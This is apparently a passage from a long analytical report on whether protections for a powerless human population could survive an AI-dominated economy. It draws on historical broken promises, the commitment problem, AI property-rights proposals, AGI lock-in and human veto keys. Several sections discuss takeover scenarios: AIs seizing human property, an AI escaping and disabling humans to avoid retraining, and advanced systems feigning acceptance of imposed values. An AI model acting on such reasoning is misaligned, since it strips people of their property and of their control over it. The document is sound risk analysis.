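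We can learn very little about the average hazard from these examples, because people cite them for having survived. If 2,000 lenders had received promises like the water board's in 1648, and each promise had a 2% chance of failing every year, about one promise would be expected to survive today. Many other promises did fail. Napoleon cut the interest on the Dutch national debt to a third in 1810. Between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed about 800 English religious houses, many of which had given food or shelter to the poor. A fair estimate would need a complete list of endowments from some early date, and a count of how many were still helping the people they were meant for.

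### Which record fits a powerless population

The hazard for constitutions is about ten times the hazard for empires, so an estimate of how long protections last depends heavily on which one is used. Neither measures exactly how long protections last. A government can replace a constitution and leave most people's rights as they were. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, and Elkins and colleagues describe its government as consistently authoritarian over that period. They also compared 92 features of constitutional texts and found that a new constitution was moderately similar to the one it replaced (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match).

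A right can also disappear while the constitution remains in force. The US constitution counts as an unbroken success in their data, but during its lifetime the Cherokees lost their homeland, and Black Southerners lost the vote even though the Fifteenth Amendment already forbade denying anyone the vote because of race.

A feature that helps a constitution last may even be bad for the people it protects. Elkins and colleagues argue that constitutions usually end because leaders want more power than the text allows. Getúlio Vargas, for example, scrapped Brazil's 1934 constitution when it would have barred his re-election. They found that constitutions last longer if they are easy to amend, because an ambitious leader can then change the rules without abandoning the whole document. But easy amendment also makes it easier to cancel a protection such as a pension. On the other hand, a small pension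 doesn't restrict a leader as a term limit does, so the hazard for constitutions could easily be too high an estimate of the hazard for pensions.

The figures for empires have a similar problem. Kemp notes that the end of a state in his data can mean anything from total collapse to a new ruling elite after a coup. A change of dynasty might ruin someone living on a court pension but make no difference to a peasant. Resilience points out that some collapses left most people better off, because the fallen state had been exploiting them.

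The closest match is still the set of promises made to people who had already given up their power, such as the samurai and the Indian princes. These cases suggested a hazard of between 1% and 10% a year. They are few and badly selected, but unlike the larger datasets on the surrounding institutions, they record what happened to the protected people.

The larger datasets are more useful for estimating one part of the hazard, the chance that a new regime won't honour its predecessor's promises. If new regimes drop a protection half the time, and regimes end as often as empires did, this adds about 0.17% a year to the hazard. Even if no regime broke its own promises, the protection would have only an 18% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If regimes instead end as often as constitutions do, it adds 1.8% a year, and the chance of lasting even a century is 16%.

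If regimes also cancel their own promises at 1% a year, the lowest rate suggested by the cases of the samurai and the princes, a promise has a 31% chance of lasting a century at the turnover rate of empires and a 6% chance at that of constitutions. AI might make regimes last much longer than they have so far. That would reduce the danger from new regimes, but an existing regime could still cancel its own promises.

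## Whether the strong have their own reasons to protect the weak

A regime that expects to rule for centuries can still cancel a pension tomorrow. If the pensioners can't stop it, the regime's goodwill might, which here includes both kindness and any selfish reasons to keep paying. The selfish reasons might last longer because they don't depend on anyone's feelings.

### Promises that rulers can't make alone

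The commitment problem can hurt the promiser too. A king who wants to borrow money may intend to repay, but lenders know that when the debt falls due he will have both the money and the army. They refuse or charge him a very high interest rate, so he would be better off if he could make himself unable to default.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast described in 1989 how England dealt with this problem. Charles II had stopped paying his bankers in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and had shown that it could remove a king, and many of the people who lent to the government had seats or friends there. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on new loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% by the 1730s. Later historians have questioned how much of this came from the new constitution. Nathan Sussman and Yishay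 Yafeh found that British borrowing stayed expensive for decades after 1688 and that its cost rose and fell mainly with wars.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used the same idea in 2000 to explain why rich elites in the 19th century gave poor people the vote. An elite facing a revolution could promise to tax itself and share the money, but it could break that promise once the threat had passed. Extending the vote made the promise more believable because poor people could still use their votes after that. In their model, an elite that faces an almost constant threat of revolution can share its money without giving up power, since the threat makes its promise believable. They suggest that this is why Germany built a welfare state before it became a full democracy. If poor people can never threaten a revolution, the elite in the model gives them neither money nor votes.

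In both accounts, people believe a promise of future benefits when the promiser also gives them the power to enforce it. This can't protect a powerless population, because a group that received such power would no longer be powerless. Someone else could hold the power for the group, but they would need a reason to use it.

### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose a ruler could make a one-time gain G by seizing what it promised to leave alone. If it does, it loses L in every later period, perhaps because lenders charge it more. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. The loss in the next period is then worth L × d today, the loss in the one after that L × d², and so on. These add up to L × d/(1 − d), so keeping the promise pays as long as

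G ≤ L × d/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, it takes a loss of at least 11.1 per period to deter a gain of 100. With d = 0.99, a loss of about 1 is enough, and with d = 0.5, the loss has to be at least 100. A ruler can have a low d because it is impatient or because it expects to lose power. If it values next year at 97% of this year and has a 10% chance of being out of office by then, d is 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87, and the loss has to be at least 14.5.

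Victims with leverage can impose some of this loss themselves by striking or fighting, but when victims are powerless, all of it has to come from third parties such as lenders, investors, allies or other property owners. The Indian princes had little such protection in 1971. Few of the government's creditors can have taken the end of payments to the princes as a sign that their own would stop too.

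A protection that passes this test today can fail it later. Suppose third parties would impose a loss of 20 a year, which is worth 180 at d = 0.9, and that seizure would bring in 100. The promise is safe for now. But if the gain grows by 3% a year and the loss stays the same, the gain exceeds the loss after 20 years. If the gain grows by 30% a year, as the value of land did in the earlier example of a machine economy, it takes three years. If the loss grows as fast as the gain, the promise stays safe. So humans in such an economy would need a deterrent that grows with it, such as, perhaps, a general loss of confidence in property rather than a fixed fine.

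### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that AIs would have reason to fear a general loss of confidence. He proposes giving them the right to earn wages and own property, so that they come to rely on the same legal system as humans. He describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect everyone else to. If a coalition of AIs seized everything humans owned, each AI would wonder whether it was next. Even AIs that were safe from seizure would suffer, because others would work and invest less and there would be less to buy. The argument doesn't depend on AIs liking humans, fearing them or trading with them, so it would apply even if humans lived entirely on income from what they own.

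His main illustration is Alaska, where private citizens and the state together own about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a civil war. Assadi accepts that they refrain partly out of affection, but he thinks the main reason is that seizing Alaskans' wealth would destroy trust in property everywhere. Each person in the other states would gain about $3,000, a poor return for making every home in the country less secure.

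He also points to war communism. Under this policy, between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks took over Russian industry without compensation, requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade. He said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40%, and the population of Moscow and what is now St Petersburg by almost 60%.

Russia was also in the middle of a civil war, so the policy caused only part of this collapse. More importantly, the Bolsheviks were taking things from people who ran factories and grew food. Peasants plant less when they expect to lose the harvest, but taking a rentier's income doesn't reduce production, because she wasn't producing anything.

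Japan after the Second World War is a closer match. Under American occupation, the government made landlords sell most of the farmland they rented out, roughly a third of all the farmland in the country, for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless. The landlords lived off rent, and their tenants did most of the work. No collapse followed, and from the mid-1950s the economy grew by nearly 10% a year for almost two decades. Factory owners could see that the reform was about farmland and had a clear limit, so they had little reason to fear losing their own property.

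Even a modest chance of a collapse could deter AIs from seizing everything, depending on how patient they are. Suppose that humans cost the AIs 2% of output a year, and that seizure would end this cost for ever. At d = 0.9, the saving is worth 18% of one year's output. A collapse as bad as Russia's, with output down by 80% for three years, would cost about 195% of a year's output, so seizure would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a collapse were below about 9%. At d = 0.99, the saving is worth 198% and the collapse costs 235%, so seizure would be worthwhile at any chance below about 84%. More patient AIs therefore have more reason to seize everything if the economy would recover in a few years, but less reason if the distrust would last as long as the gain.

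### Useful and useless owners

Filan's main objection, on AXRP, was that AIs could tell useful owners from useless ones, so they could cut off everybody who contributed nothing without giving the AIs that still did useful work a reason to worry. He also thought Alaskans were a poor comparison, because they could fight back to some extent and other Americans are in much the same position.

Assadi replied that every AI will probably become useless one day. He imagined three kinds of AI, ranked from A, the weakest, to C, the best. Type A might be useful now, but better models will eventually replace it, and it will then live on its savings, as humans do. A rule that lets the useless lose everything would therefore be bad for any AI that expects to be replaced.

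How much fear this requires depends on how much humans own. If humans owned 2% of all wealth and the AIs divided it in proportion to what they already had, each AI would become about 2% richer. An increase of two percentage points in its own chance of losing everything would cancel that gain. If the danger were 20 years away and d were 0.9 a year, the increase would have to be about 17 points. But if humans owned 30%, dividing it would make each AI 43% richer. On this reasoning, humans would be safer as their share of the economy shrank.

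The argument also assumes that AIs keep getting better. Filan suggested that existing AIs might be upgraded, or that improvement might run out. Assadi answered that humans might be upgraded too, and that changing fashions could make an AI obsolete even if improvement stopped. Filan doubted that humans would be as easy to upgrade, since engineers can design an AI with upgrades in mind and nobody designed the human brain.

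If improvement does end, the last generation of AIs would have no successors to fear, and so no reason of this kind to respect anybody else's property. The generation before it would know this and could expect to lose its savings whatever it did, so it might as well seize what it could. The same reasoning applies to each earlier generation. AIs can avoid this conclusion only if they never become nearly certain which generation will be the last. A small chance of being the last wouldn't change a generation's incentives much.

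Assadi's second argument is about AIs that will never become obsolete. If these AIs seized human property, weaker AIs might stop working for them or demand much higher pay. Filan imagined a workforce of 60% top AIs and 40% weaker ones. The top AIs could kill the weaker ones and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Human conquerors could not copy themselves this way. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs might destroy their computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. In this argument, humans are safe because weaker AIs have leverage and see a threat to humans as a threat to themselves.

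Filan's point that one seizure makes others more likely is a serious problem for Assadi, because his argument relies on it. On his account, AIs hold back for fear of starting a chain reaction, so they lose that reason once one has started. The protection could therefore be very strong until the first seizure and then fail completely, which supports the premise of no recovery.

People's treatment of pigs is some evidence on whether anyone behaves as Assadi expects. Filan asked why humans don't spare pigs to set a good example for future AIs. Assadi answered that pigs don't respect anybody's rights either, and that most people have never considered how AIs will treat them. Filan replied that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians either, though they presumably think about this a lot. Assadi said he would consider becoming a vegetarian again. The comparison isn't exact, because pigs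 never owned property under a shared legal system, but the exchange suggests that the fear of being next is weak when the victims seem different enough.

### How useful humans would need to be

Other writers also hope that law will protect humans, but they disagree about whether humans need to be useful. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. Salib explained their reasoning to Filan in another episode of the podcast, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company that owns an AI can switch it off or retrain it if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong. The AI therefore has a reason to escape and disable humans first, and humans have a reason to act before it does. A contract not to kill each other would be worthless, since no judge would be left to enforce it. But small commercial contracts are enforceable, and each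 one makes both sides better off. Because trade can go on indefinitely, its gains can eventually be worth more than winning a single war.

For this to work, humans must have something to sell. Salib relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. A tax lawyer who earns $2,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $1,000 of income. She is better off paying a slower accountant $300 to do it in an hour. Similarly, an AI might pay people to sweep its server rooms and use all its computing power for something it valued more. Filan objected that the wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining the job to a human might take more effort than the job was worth. Salib agreed that both were possible.

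He also agreed that the argument fails if both sides can see that trade will soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose trade with humans is worth 12 a year to the AIs, seizing everything would bring in 100, and d is 0.9. If the trade will last forever, it is worth 108, and the AIs keep the peace. If they know it will end after ten years, it is worth only 70, and they do better to attack at once. They would need to expect at least 25 more years of trade for peace to be the better choice. The proposal therefore protects humans who still have leverage, and may delay when the dependence premise becomes true.

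The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who also wants to give AIs a stake in existing laws, assumes that humans will be useful at first but not later. Early on, humans own the computers, capital and factories, and can do physical work that the first AIs can't, so AIs that cooperate with them should outgrow any that go off on their own. Later, he thinks, humans might resemble American pensioners, who live partly on taxes that workers pay because dodging them would be more trouble. But pensioners can vote, and leaving would become easier for AIs as they built their own supply chains.

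Hanson, like Assadi, assumes that the weak will be of no use to the strong in the long run. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree doesn't much care about the locals' values, as long as prices are low and nobody robs her. He thinks humans could prosper for a long time if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds the condition that robots gain power gradually and peacefully, and says they would then have no more reason to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100. Both comparisons have the same weakness, since no robot will ever become an old human.

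### Who would enforce the law

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a fuller account of why Hanson's shared law might hold. It describes law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of the group without being reported, and every person approached has a reason to report the plan. A successful robbery would also set a precedent that threatened many of the robbers. Neither obstacle depends on human feelings, so both could deter AIs. Such a system can protect even completely powerless humans, provided that power is spread among many others who uphold the law.

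The same point explains one of Assadi's examples. Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though it is far better organised and he probably couldn't follow its contracts. But both are subject to a government stronger than Amazon. If one AI became stronger than everyone else combined, nobody could protect humans in this way, and Assadi accepts that his proposal wouldn't help then. He puts the chance of a sudden, self-reinforcing leap in AI software at 5% to 10%. On AXRP, he gave a similar figure for the chance of something like human extinction or enslavement if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are total risks, and he gave no yearly rate.

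Power could also become concentrated without a sudden leap. Papazyan (2024), in *Power Consolidation in Groups*, models several family lines that compete for resources in every generation. A line with more power is more likely to win, but building up power quickly is expensive. Competitors try hardest when they are evenly matched, while those who fall behind get discouraged and let their power decay. Equal power among N lines is stable only if

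(N − 1) × λ/N² > c

where λ measures how reliably greater power wins and c is the cost of keeping up the last bit of power. If λ is 4 and c is 0.5, the left side is 0.56 for six lines and 0.49 for seven, so six can remain equal but seven can't. In large societies, power ends up with one line or a few.

Papazyan adds that the result reverses if the competitors are extremely patient. Everyone then builds up full power, because the sacrifice is temporary and the benefit lasts for ever. AIs might be patient enough for this, which would leave many equally strong AIs to uphold the law. Humans would gain from such a balance only indirectly, since they couldn't build up power themselves. The model also leaves out law and assumes a contest in every generation, so it doesn't show whether law would survive among AIs. It does give a reason to doubt that a balance between many AIs would sustain itself.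 If it collapsed, a handful of dominant AIs could agree to rob humans far more easily than millions could.

### A line that leaves out only humans

Many equally powerful AIs might still agree to exclude only humans from protection. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns that an obvious line between humans and AIs makes this easier. Each AI would expect the others to take its side, so joining in would be less risky. If no other division were as clear, robbing humans would also look like a special case that set no precedent for robbing other AIs.

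This is a better objection to Assadi than the one about usefulness. A rule against human owners doesn't threaten AIs, because they can't become human, whereas they could become useless and fall under a rule against useless owners. Assadi asks why the line should fall between humans and AIs when it could just as well fall between two alliances that each include both. He thinks that denying AIs rights would create the division that people ought to avoid. He may be right, but giving AIs equal rights wouldn't make humans harder to recognise.

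In the past, clear lines between people whose property was protected and people whose property wasn't have held for a long time. The United States took Native land for about a century while property remained secure for most white Americans. In the First World War it also seized German-owned businesses, including the American branch of the drug company Bayer, which it sold at auction. Other investors kept buying American shares. So mixing human and AI property in the same companies might not protect AIs much, because a government can look up who owns which shares.

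A vague line between the persecuted group and everyone else has protected some people. Assadi takes the phrase "first they came for" from a poem by the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who had supported Hitler and accepted discrimination against Jews. Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own church, who belonged to both the persecuted group and his own. The regime also hesitated where its victims had close ties to people it still needed. Most of the German Jews who survived the war in Germany without going into hiding were married to non-Jews.

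Software copies of human minds, people with machine parts, and AIs that regarded particular humans as family would all blur the line around humans. Anyone who attacked humans would then face awkward questions about who else counted as human. The line would be sharper if all humans lived on reserves, under their own laws, on incomes that no AI shared. Unfortunately, many plans for looking after humans, such as a basic income paid only to them, would draw a sharp line.

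### Losing without a breach of the law

AIs might not need to break any law to end legal protections for humans. Hanson mentions in *Prefer Law to Values* that people who admit many immigrants might worry that the newcomers "could vote to overturn the law". AIs with votes could do that once their copies outnumbered humans.

Humans could try to give AIs property without votes, as Assadi proposes. But humans would then face the commitment problem, because a human parliament could promise AIs their wages and later tax those wages away. If AIs doubted the promise, they would have little stake in the system and little reason to defend it. The rich elites in Acemoglu and Robinson's account made such promises believable by giving up power, and humans might have to do the same. But giving AIs that power could also let them rewrite property law.

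They could do so with rules that treated everyone alike. Suppose humans own 2% of all wealth, and the government taxes all wealth at 2% a year and spends the money on things that only AIs use. The AIs as a group get back everything they pay and a little more, while humans get nothing back. If all wealth otherwise grew at the same rate, the human share would halve in about 34 years. The tax would move only 0.04% of all wealth from humans to AIs each year, so no AI would have to want human property for this to happen, and AI voters might not even notice. Britain's landowners lost much of their wealth to death duties in the same lawful way, and owners of other property went on investing.

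A tax on land would work faster. Many economists like the idea of taxing land at close to its full rental value, because this encourages owners to put it to its best use. In a machine economy, the best use of a garden might be a data centre, and a family without wages couldn't pay the tax. The government could also buy the land compulsorily at its market price. The family would then be rich, but it would have no home unless it could still afford one elsewhere.

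Some taxes would be hard to impose on humans alone, and AIs that expected to live on savings would oppose heavy taxes on wealth. Their opposition would protect human shares and bonds better than human homes and farms. AIs need land for computers and power plants but not for gardens, so only those that cared about people would defend a tax exemption for gardens.

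## Whether protection can be designed to last

A vote or a tax can lawfully take humans' property only if somebody can still change the rules after humans have lost their power. One response would be to make the rules permanent before then. Human institutions have never kept rules fixed for long, because the people who run them die, change their minds or lose wars. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work humans can, would make permanent rules possible. They think AGI-based institutions could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

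An institution with a 90% chance of lasting a million years has an average hazard of about one in ten million a year, roughly 30,000 times lower than the hazard for empires. The possibility of such an institution is the most serious argument against the premise that the hazard does not decline enough.

Lock-in is a state in which an institution or set of values is very unlikely to change for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky made it part of his case that this century may be the most important ever, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he admits that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and his co-authors have since set out the steps in more detail.

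### How an institution could stop changing

The first step is to preserve the goals. A written constitution preserves only words, and later readers disagree about what they mean. Engineers could also preserve an AGI that understood the founders' intentions, because it would be a file of numbers that they could copy exactly and store in many places. In a dispute, officials could load the original and ask it what the founders intended. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

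Stored copies can decay, but they can be used to correct each other. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and at the end of the year the majority version replaces any copy that differs. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 0.03%. With five it is about 0.001%, and with 11 it is about one in two billion. An institution that kept adding copies could reduce this yearly risk fast enough that its sum over all time would be finite.

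The AGIs that do the daily work would have to learn, and their goals might drift as they learned. The stored original could examine them regularly and replace any whose goals had changed. Police and military robots designed to obey the constitution would enforce it and stop anyone from building robots that didn't obey it.

The last step is to deal with rivals. MacAskill's main example is a single dominant power, which could be a country, an alliance or a company. He adds that several powers could each lock in their own system if defence became much easier than attack. New inventions would stop upsetting the balance once society had discovered nearly everything it could.

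Together these steps would remove several of the hazards that history suggests. The decision-maker would have no successors with different views, moral fashions would not affect it, and no competitor could punish it for being generous. Land might still become scarce, but a constitution could specify in advance who keeps it.

Finnveden and colleagues allow some exceptions, mostly remote ones such as a more powerful alien civilisation or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy. A more immediate problem is that the scheme relies on alignment, meaning that engineers can give an AGI the goals they intend. Error correction preserves whatever is in the file, so if the original AGI had misunderstood the founders or pretended to share their goals, all 11 copies would have the same fault.

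MacAskill argues that a regime could start with much less than this. Leaders who can secure their power for ten years might use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Longer stages alone do not make the regime permanently safe. If each stage carries a 10% risk of failure, the regime has a 48% chance of surviving seven stages, or 1,270 years, and a 12% chance of surviving 20 stages, or about ten million years. If the risk also halves at every stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has an 81% chance of lasting for ever.

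These methods don't favour the powerless, because they would preserve a constitution whether it guaranteed every human an income or nothing. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. He also thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be cruel.

### When most of the danger comes early

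Lock-in could end a protection's time of perils. Suppose a protection has a 2% chance of failing each year during a 30-year transition to an AI-run economy, and lock-in then cuts that to 0.0001% a year. The protection would have about a 55% chance of surviving the transition. Nearly 99% of its total risk of failing over the transition and the next 10,000 years would come during the transition.

| | Survives the transition | Still in force 10,000 years later |
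|---|---|---|
| 2% a year for 30 years, then 0.0001% | 55% | 54% |
| The same, but with no risk at all afterwards | 55% | 55% |
| The same, but with a 15-year transition | 74% | 73% |
| The same, but with 1% a year in the transition | 74% | 73% |

Making the later era perfectly safe adds one percentage point, while halving either the length or the danger of the transition adds 19 points. On these assumptions, the argument from compounding risk is a poor reason to worry about the distant future.

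The 2% annual risk of failure is only an illustration. The promises to the samurai and the Indian princes suggest a risk of 1% to 10% a year. A protection's chance of lasting 30 years would be 74% at the low end of that range and 4% at the high end.

Lock-in also strengthens the premise of no recovery. Suppose that people regain lost protections at a rate of 5% a year during the transition. They then have about a 75% chance of being protected when the 30-year transition ends. But anyone unprotected at that point stays unprotected, because locked-in institutions don't restore protections any more than they remove them. The Menominee got their legal status back after 12 years because American policy could still change.

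### What entrenched law has achieved

People have long tried to bind their successors by law. They write clauses that nobody may amend, require more than a simple majority for changes, or ask foreign states to guarantee a promise.

When South Africa was formed in 1910, its constitution used a supermajority rule to protect the voting rights of people who had very little power. Black and Coloured (mixed-race) men could vote in the Cape if they met certain qualifications, and Parliament could remove them from the electoral roll because of their race only by a two-thirds vote of both houses sitting together. In 1936 Parliament removed the Black voters by 169 votes to 11. In 1951 the government tried to remove the Coloured voters by an ordinary majority, and the courts stopped it. The government then enlarged the Senate from 48 seats to 89, filled it with supporters and put more judges on the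 highest court. In 1956 it won the two-thirds vote it needed, and the judges upheld the result by ten to one.

The rule therefore protected Black voters for 26 years and Coloured voters for 46. It delayed a determined government for five years, which could have mattered if the government had lost an election in that time. India's two-thirds rule delayed the end of the privy purses by 15 months, and Indira Gandhi won the election held during that delay.

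Constitutional clauses that nobody may amend have become much more common. The legal scholar Yaniv Roznai found them in 17% of constitutions written before 1945 and in more than half of those written between 1989 and 2013. Germany's constitution of 1949 forbids any amendment that affects human dignity or the basic principles of democracy, and the ban has held for over 75 years. But no German government in that time has seriously wanted to abolish either, so nobody has tested the clause very hard.

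Honduras's 1982 constitution limited presidents to one term and prohibited any amendment of that limit. In 2015 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the limit could not be applied because it violated basic rights, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term two years later. The government didn't need to amend the text because friendly judges had reinterpreted it. The Lone Wolf ruling worked in much the same way when it described a forced sale as a change of investment.

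Foreign guarantees depend on whether the guarantor still cares and can still act. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its way of life for 50 years after the 1997 handover, until 2047. Hong Kong's economy was nearly a fifth the size of China's in 1997, but only about 2% by 2020. That year China imposed a security law that made much political opposition dangerous, and in 2021 it cut the share of directly elected seats in the legislature from half to less than a quarter. Britain protested and offered many residents a way to emigrate.

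Protection has lasted far better in the Åland Islands. In 1921 the League of Nations gave these Swedish-speaking islands to Finland, which had to guarantee their language and self-government. The League dissolved in 1946, but the islands, which now have about 30,000 people, still govern themselves. Like the British monarchy, this arrangement has lasted a long time and is easy to maintain. Finland would gain little by breaking its promise and could damage its good relations with Sweden.

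In all the failures, somebody with enough power captured the institution that was supposed to stop them. An AGI-enforced constitution is meant to prevent this, since a government can't pack a court of identical copies of an AGI. It could also solve the commitment problem. MacAskill suggests that two countries could bind themselves to a treaty by building it into their military and police AIs, provided each could inspect the other's systems. If a strong party could bind itself to a weak one in this way, the weak party would no longer need to be able to punish a breach.

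But the strong party would have to agree to this first. It has the most reason to agree while the weak party can still withhold something the strong party wants, so humans would have to obtain such a guarantee before they lost their leverage. They would also have to trust the inspection, which they might be unable to carry out without help from AIs.

Interpretation would remain difficult even if the original AGI served as a perfectly stable judge. Suppose a constitution reserves 2% of output for humans, and engineers later learn to make software copies of human minds. If the copies count as human, a few people could copy themselves a billion times and take nearly all of the 2%. If they don't count, people who have moved into software lose their share. The AGI would always give the same answer, but the founders might never have considered that answer.

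### Advisers that warn the people they serve

In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expanded on the reply that loyal AIs would warn people in time. He argued that shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they would ask for such warnings and would not hand a company or ministry to an AI that served the organisation instead of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also finds the paper's case for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated, but takes more seriously a version in which the AIs are somewhat misaligned without seeking power.

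A critic in the same discussion answered with a model of two rival groups, A and B. Each week the humans in A ask their AIs to make the group as powerful as possible, while the humans in B add the condition that they themselves must stay in charge. The critic predicted that A would win and that its humans would end up with no power.

Greenblatt replied that B's condition would put it at very little disadvantage. Its AIs could pursue power just as A's did, and let the humans decide later what to do with it. The main disadvantage would come earlier, if B had to delay to align its AIs. He supposed that B was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, that B spent one month on alignment, and that this work had a 50% chance of success. B would then win with an aligned AI one time in six, compared with one time in two if alignment took no time and was certain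 to succeed. He thought B would face this disadvantage only once.

The total risk of misalignment depends heavily on whether the risk arises only once or with every new generation of AIs. If every generation carries a 10% risk, the chance that all of the first ten are aligned is only 35%. But if the first aligned generation can reliably align its successors, nearly all the danger is in the transition.

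Duvenaud accepted in his replies that the objection was good and that solving alignment might be enough. His doubt, as in his interview, was about coordination. He asked whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagined several small states in an arms race, each with an AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't take back. The weaker ones might reject a complicated compromise because they suspected it would disempower them later.

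Duvenaud also compared humans to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have human lawyers, who are completely loyal and see the danger coming. But the lawyers spend their time on the monkeys' affairs while other people get rich, so they gradually become a small and unimportant group. Developers and tax collectors want the forest, and eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell and then run out of money paying rent. Duvenaud admitted that the analogy is complicated. It seems to me weakest where the lawyers fail to get rich, since loyal lawyers could presumably invest on the monkeys' behalf and earn what everyone else earned, although the taxes would be harder to avoid.

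A loyal adviser can also be forbidden to help. One participant imagined an AI telling a citizen that humanity was losing control and that only radical government reform would prevent this, then adding that it couldn't legally advise on how to achieve the reform.

Greenblatt's argument is strongest for people who already have power. He expected some humans to keep control if alignment succeeded and thought they could keep everyone else alive at little expense, but added that this should not reassure the typical person. For most people, loyal AIs would mean depending on a few rich or powerful humans instead of on machines. Like the Meiji government and Indira Gandhi, those few would be able to stop paying the people who depended on them, and their own AIs would honestly tell them that nobody could prevent it.

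### AIs that care only slightly

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that AIs might spare humans even if they cared about them very little, because keeping people alive would take only a tiny part of their resources. He argues that AIs will quite possibly have at least that small concern for existing people.

The share of output needed to support humans depends on the timing. In the discussion of the paper, Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everybody at about 1% of today's world output. Another participant objected that living as comfortably as people do now takes nearly all of it. If the economy grows by 30% a year and these costs stay the same, the cost of this comfort will fall to 1% of output after 18 years and to one-millionth after 53. An AI that would spend 1% of output on humans could feed them from the start but couldn't keep them this comfortable until year 18. One that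 would spend a millionth couldn't feed them until year 35. Slight concern for humans is therefore least useful during the transition, when the danger is greatest.

The calculation leaves out land, whose cost would keep pace with the economy as long as growth stayed on Earth. Once growth moved into space, sparing the Earth would be a much smaller sacrifice, because it receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, answered that people who own a great deal don't give away small amounts just because they are small. He compared asking for this share of sunlight to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77, which would be the same share of Arnault's fortune.

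Yudkowsky's comparison shows that wealth alone won't make an AI generous, and Christiano can accept that. Arnault presumably would pay $77 to prevent a stranger's death in front of him, and in the comparison one such payment would save all of humanity. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether AIs will have any such concern for people at all.

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, has raised a more difficult objection. An AI's slight concern might be for something that only resembles human welfare. The AI might then satisfy this concern by making new beings that are easier to please, or by keeping a few thousand people as a sample. Most people would regard either outcome as a disaster. The concern must be for people who exist and for what they want for themselves, which is much more specific than being kind in some way.

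Protection must also last. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that developers can't ensure this by training an AI to follow a written constitution, because an advanced system would pretend to accept the imposed values while looking for a way to discard them. It proposes that AIs which value their own autonomy and creativity could come to see why other agents value theirs, and would then respect humans in return for respect. This is speculation about systems that do not exist, and respect for autonomy would not necessarily include paying anybody's living costs. The proposal also conflicts with the method of exact copies. An AI that is free to change its values for its own reasons, as people are, may one day find a reason to stop caring about humans.

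### Keeping some leverage

Locked-in law and kind AIs would both leave humans depending on goodwill, though that goodwill might be very stable. Another approach is to avoid this dependence, which the argument assumes, by ensuring that humans always control something AI-run institutions need. For example, humans might hold a veto over constitutional changes, control computing power in many separate places, or have to approve certain acts, such as retraining the AIs that command the police.

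A veto written into law is only another protection, because it depends on other people respecting it. British monarchs can in theory refuse to sign a bill passed by Parliament, but none has done so since 1708, and one who tried would probably lose the power. To count as leverage, a veto must have a physical effect. For example, the chips that run the AIs could be built to shut down unless human key-holders renewed the chips' licences every month.

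Spreading the keys among many people would make them harder to capture. Suppose there are nine key-holders, each with a 20% chance over a decade of being captured through bribery, threats or deception, and any five can approve a change. If these dangers are independent, the chance that five or more are captured is about 2%. If one AI can use the same argument on all nine, and it persuades either all of them or none, the chance is 20%, the same as with a single key-holder. Requiring eight approvals instead of five would make a takeover much harder, but any two captured key-holders could then block every reform, and the chance that at least two are captured is 56%.

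Poland shows how badly a veto can go wrong. From 1652 a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had passed, and neighbouring powers bribed members to do so. During Augustus III's three-decade reign, only one parliament passed any laws. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. A state whose AIs must wait for human approval could fall behind in the same way, though less dramatically, if its rivals' AIs didn't have to wait. This risk is the main reason Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps unless countries agree on them.

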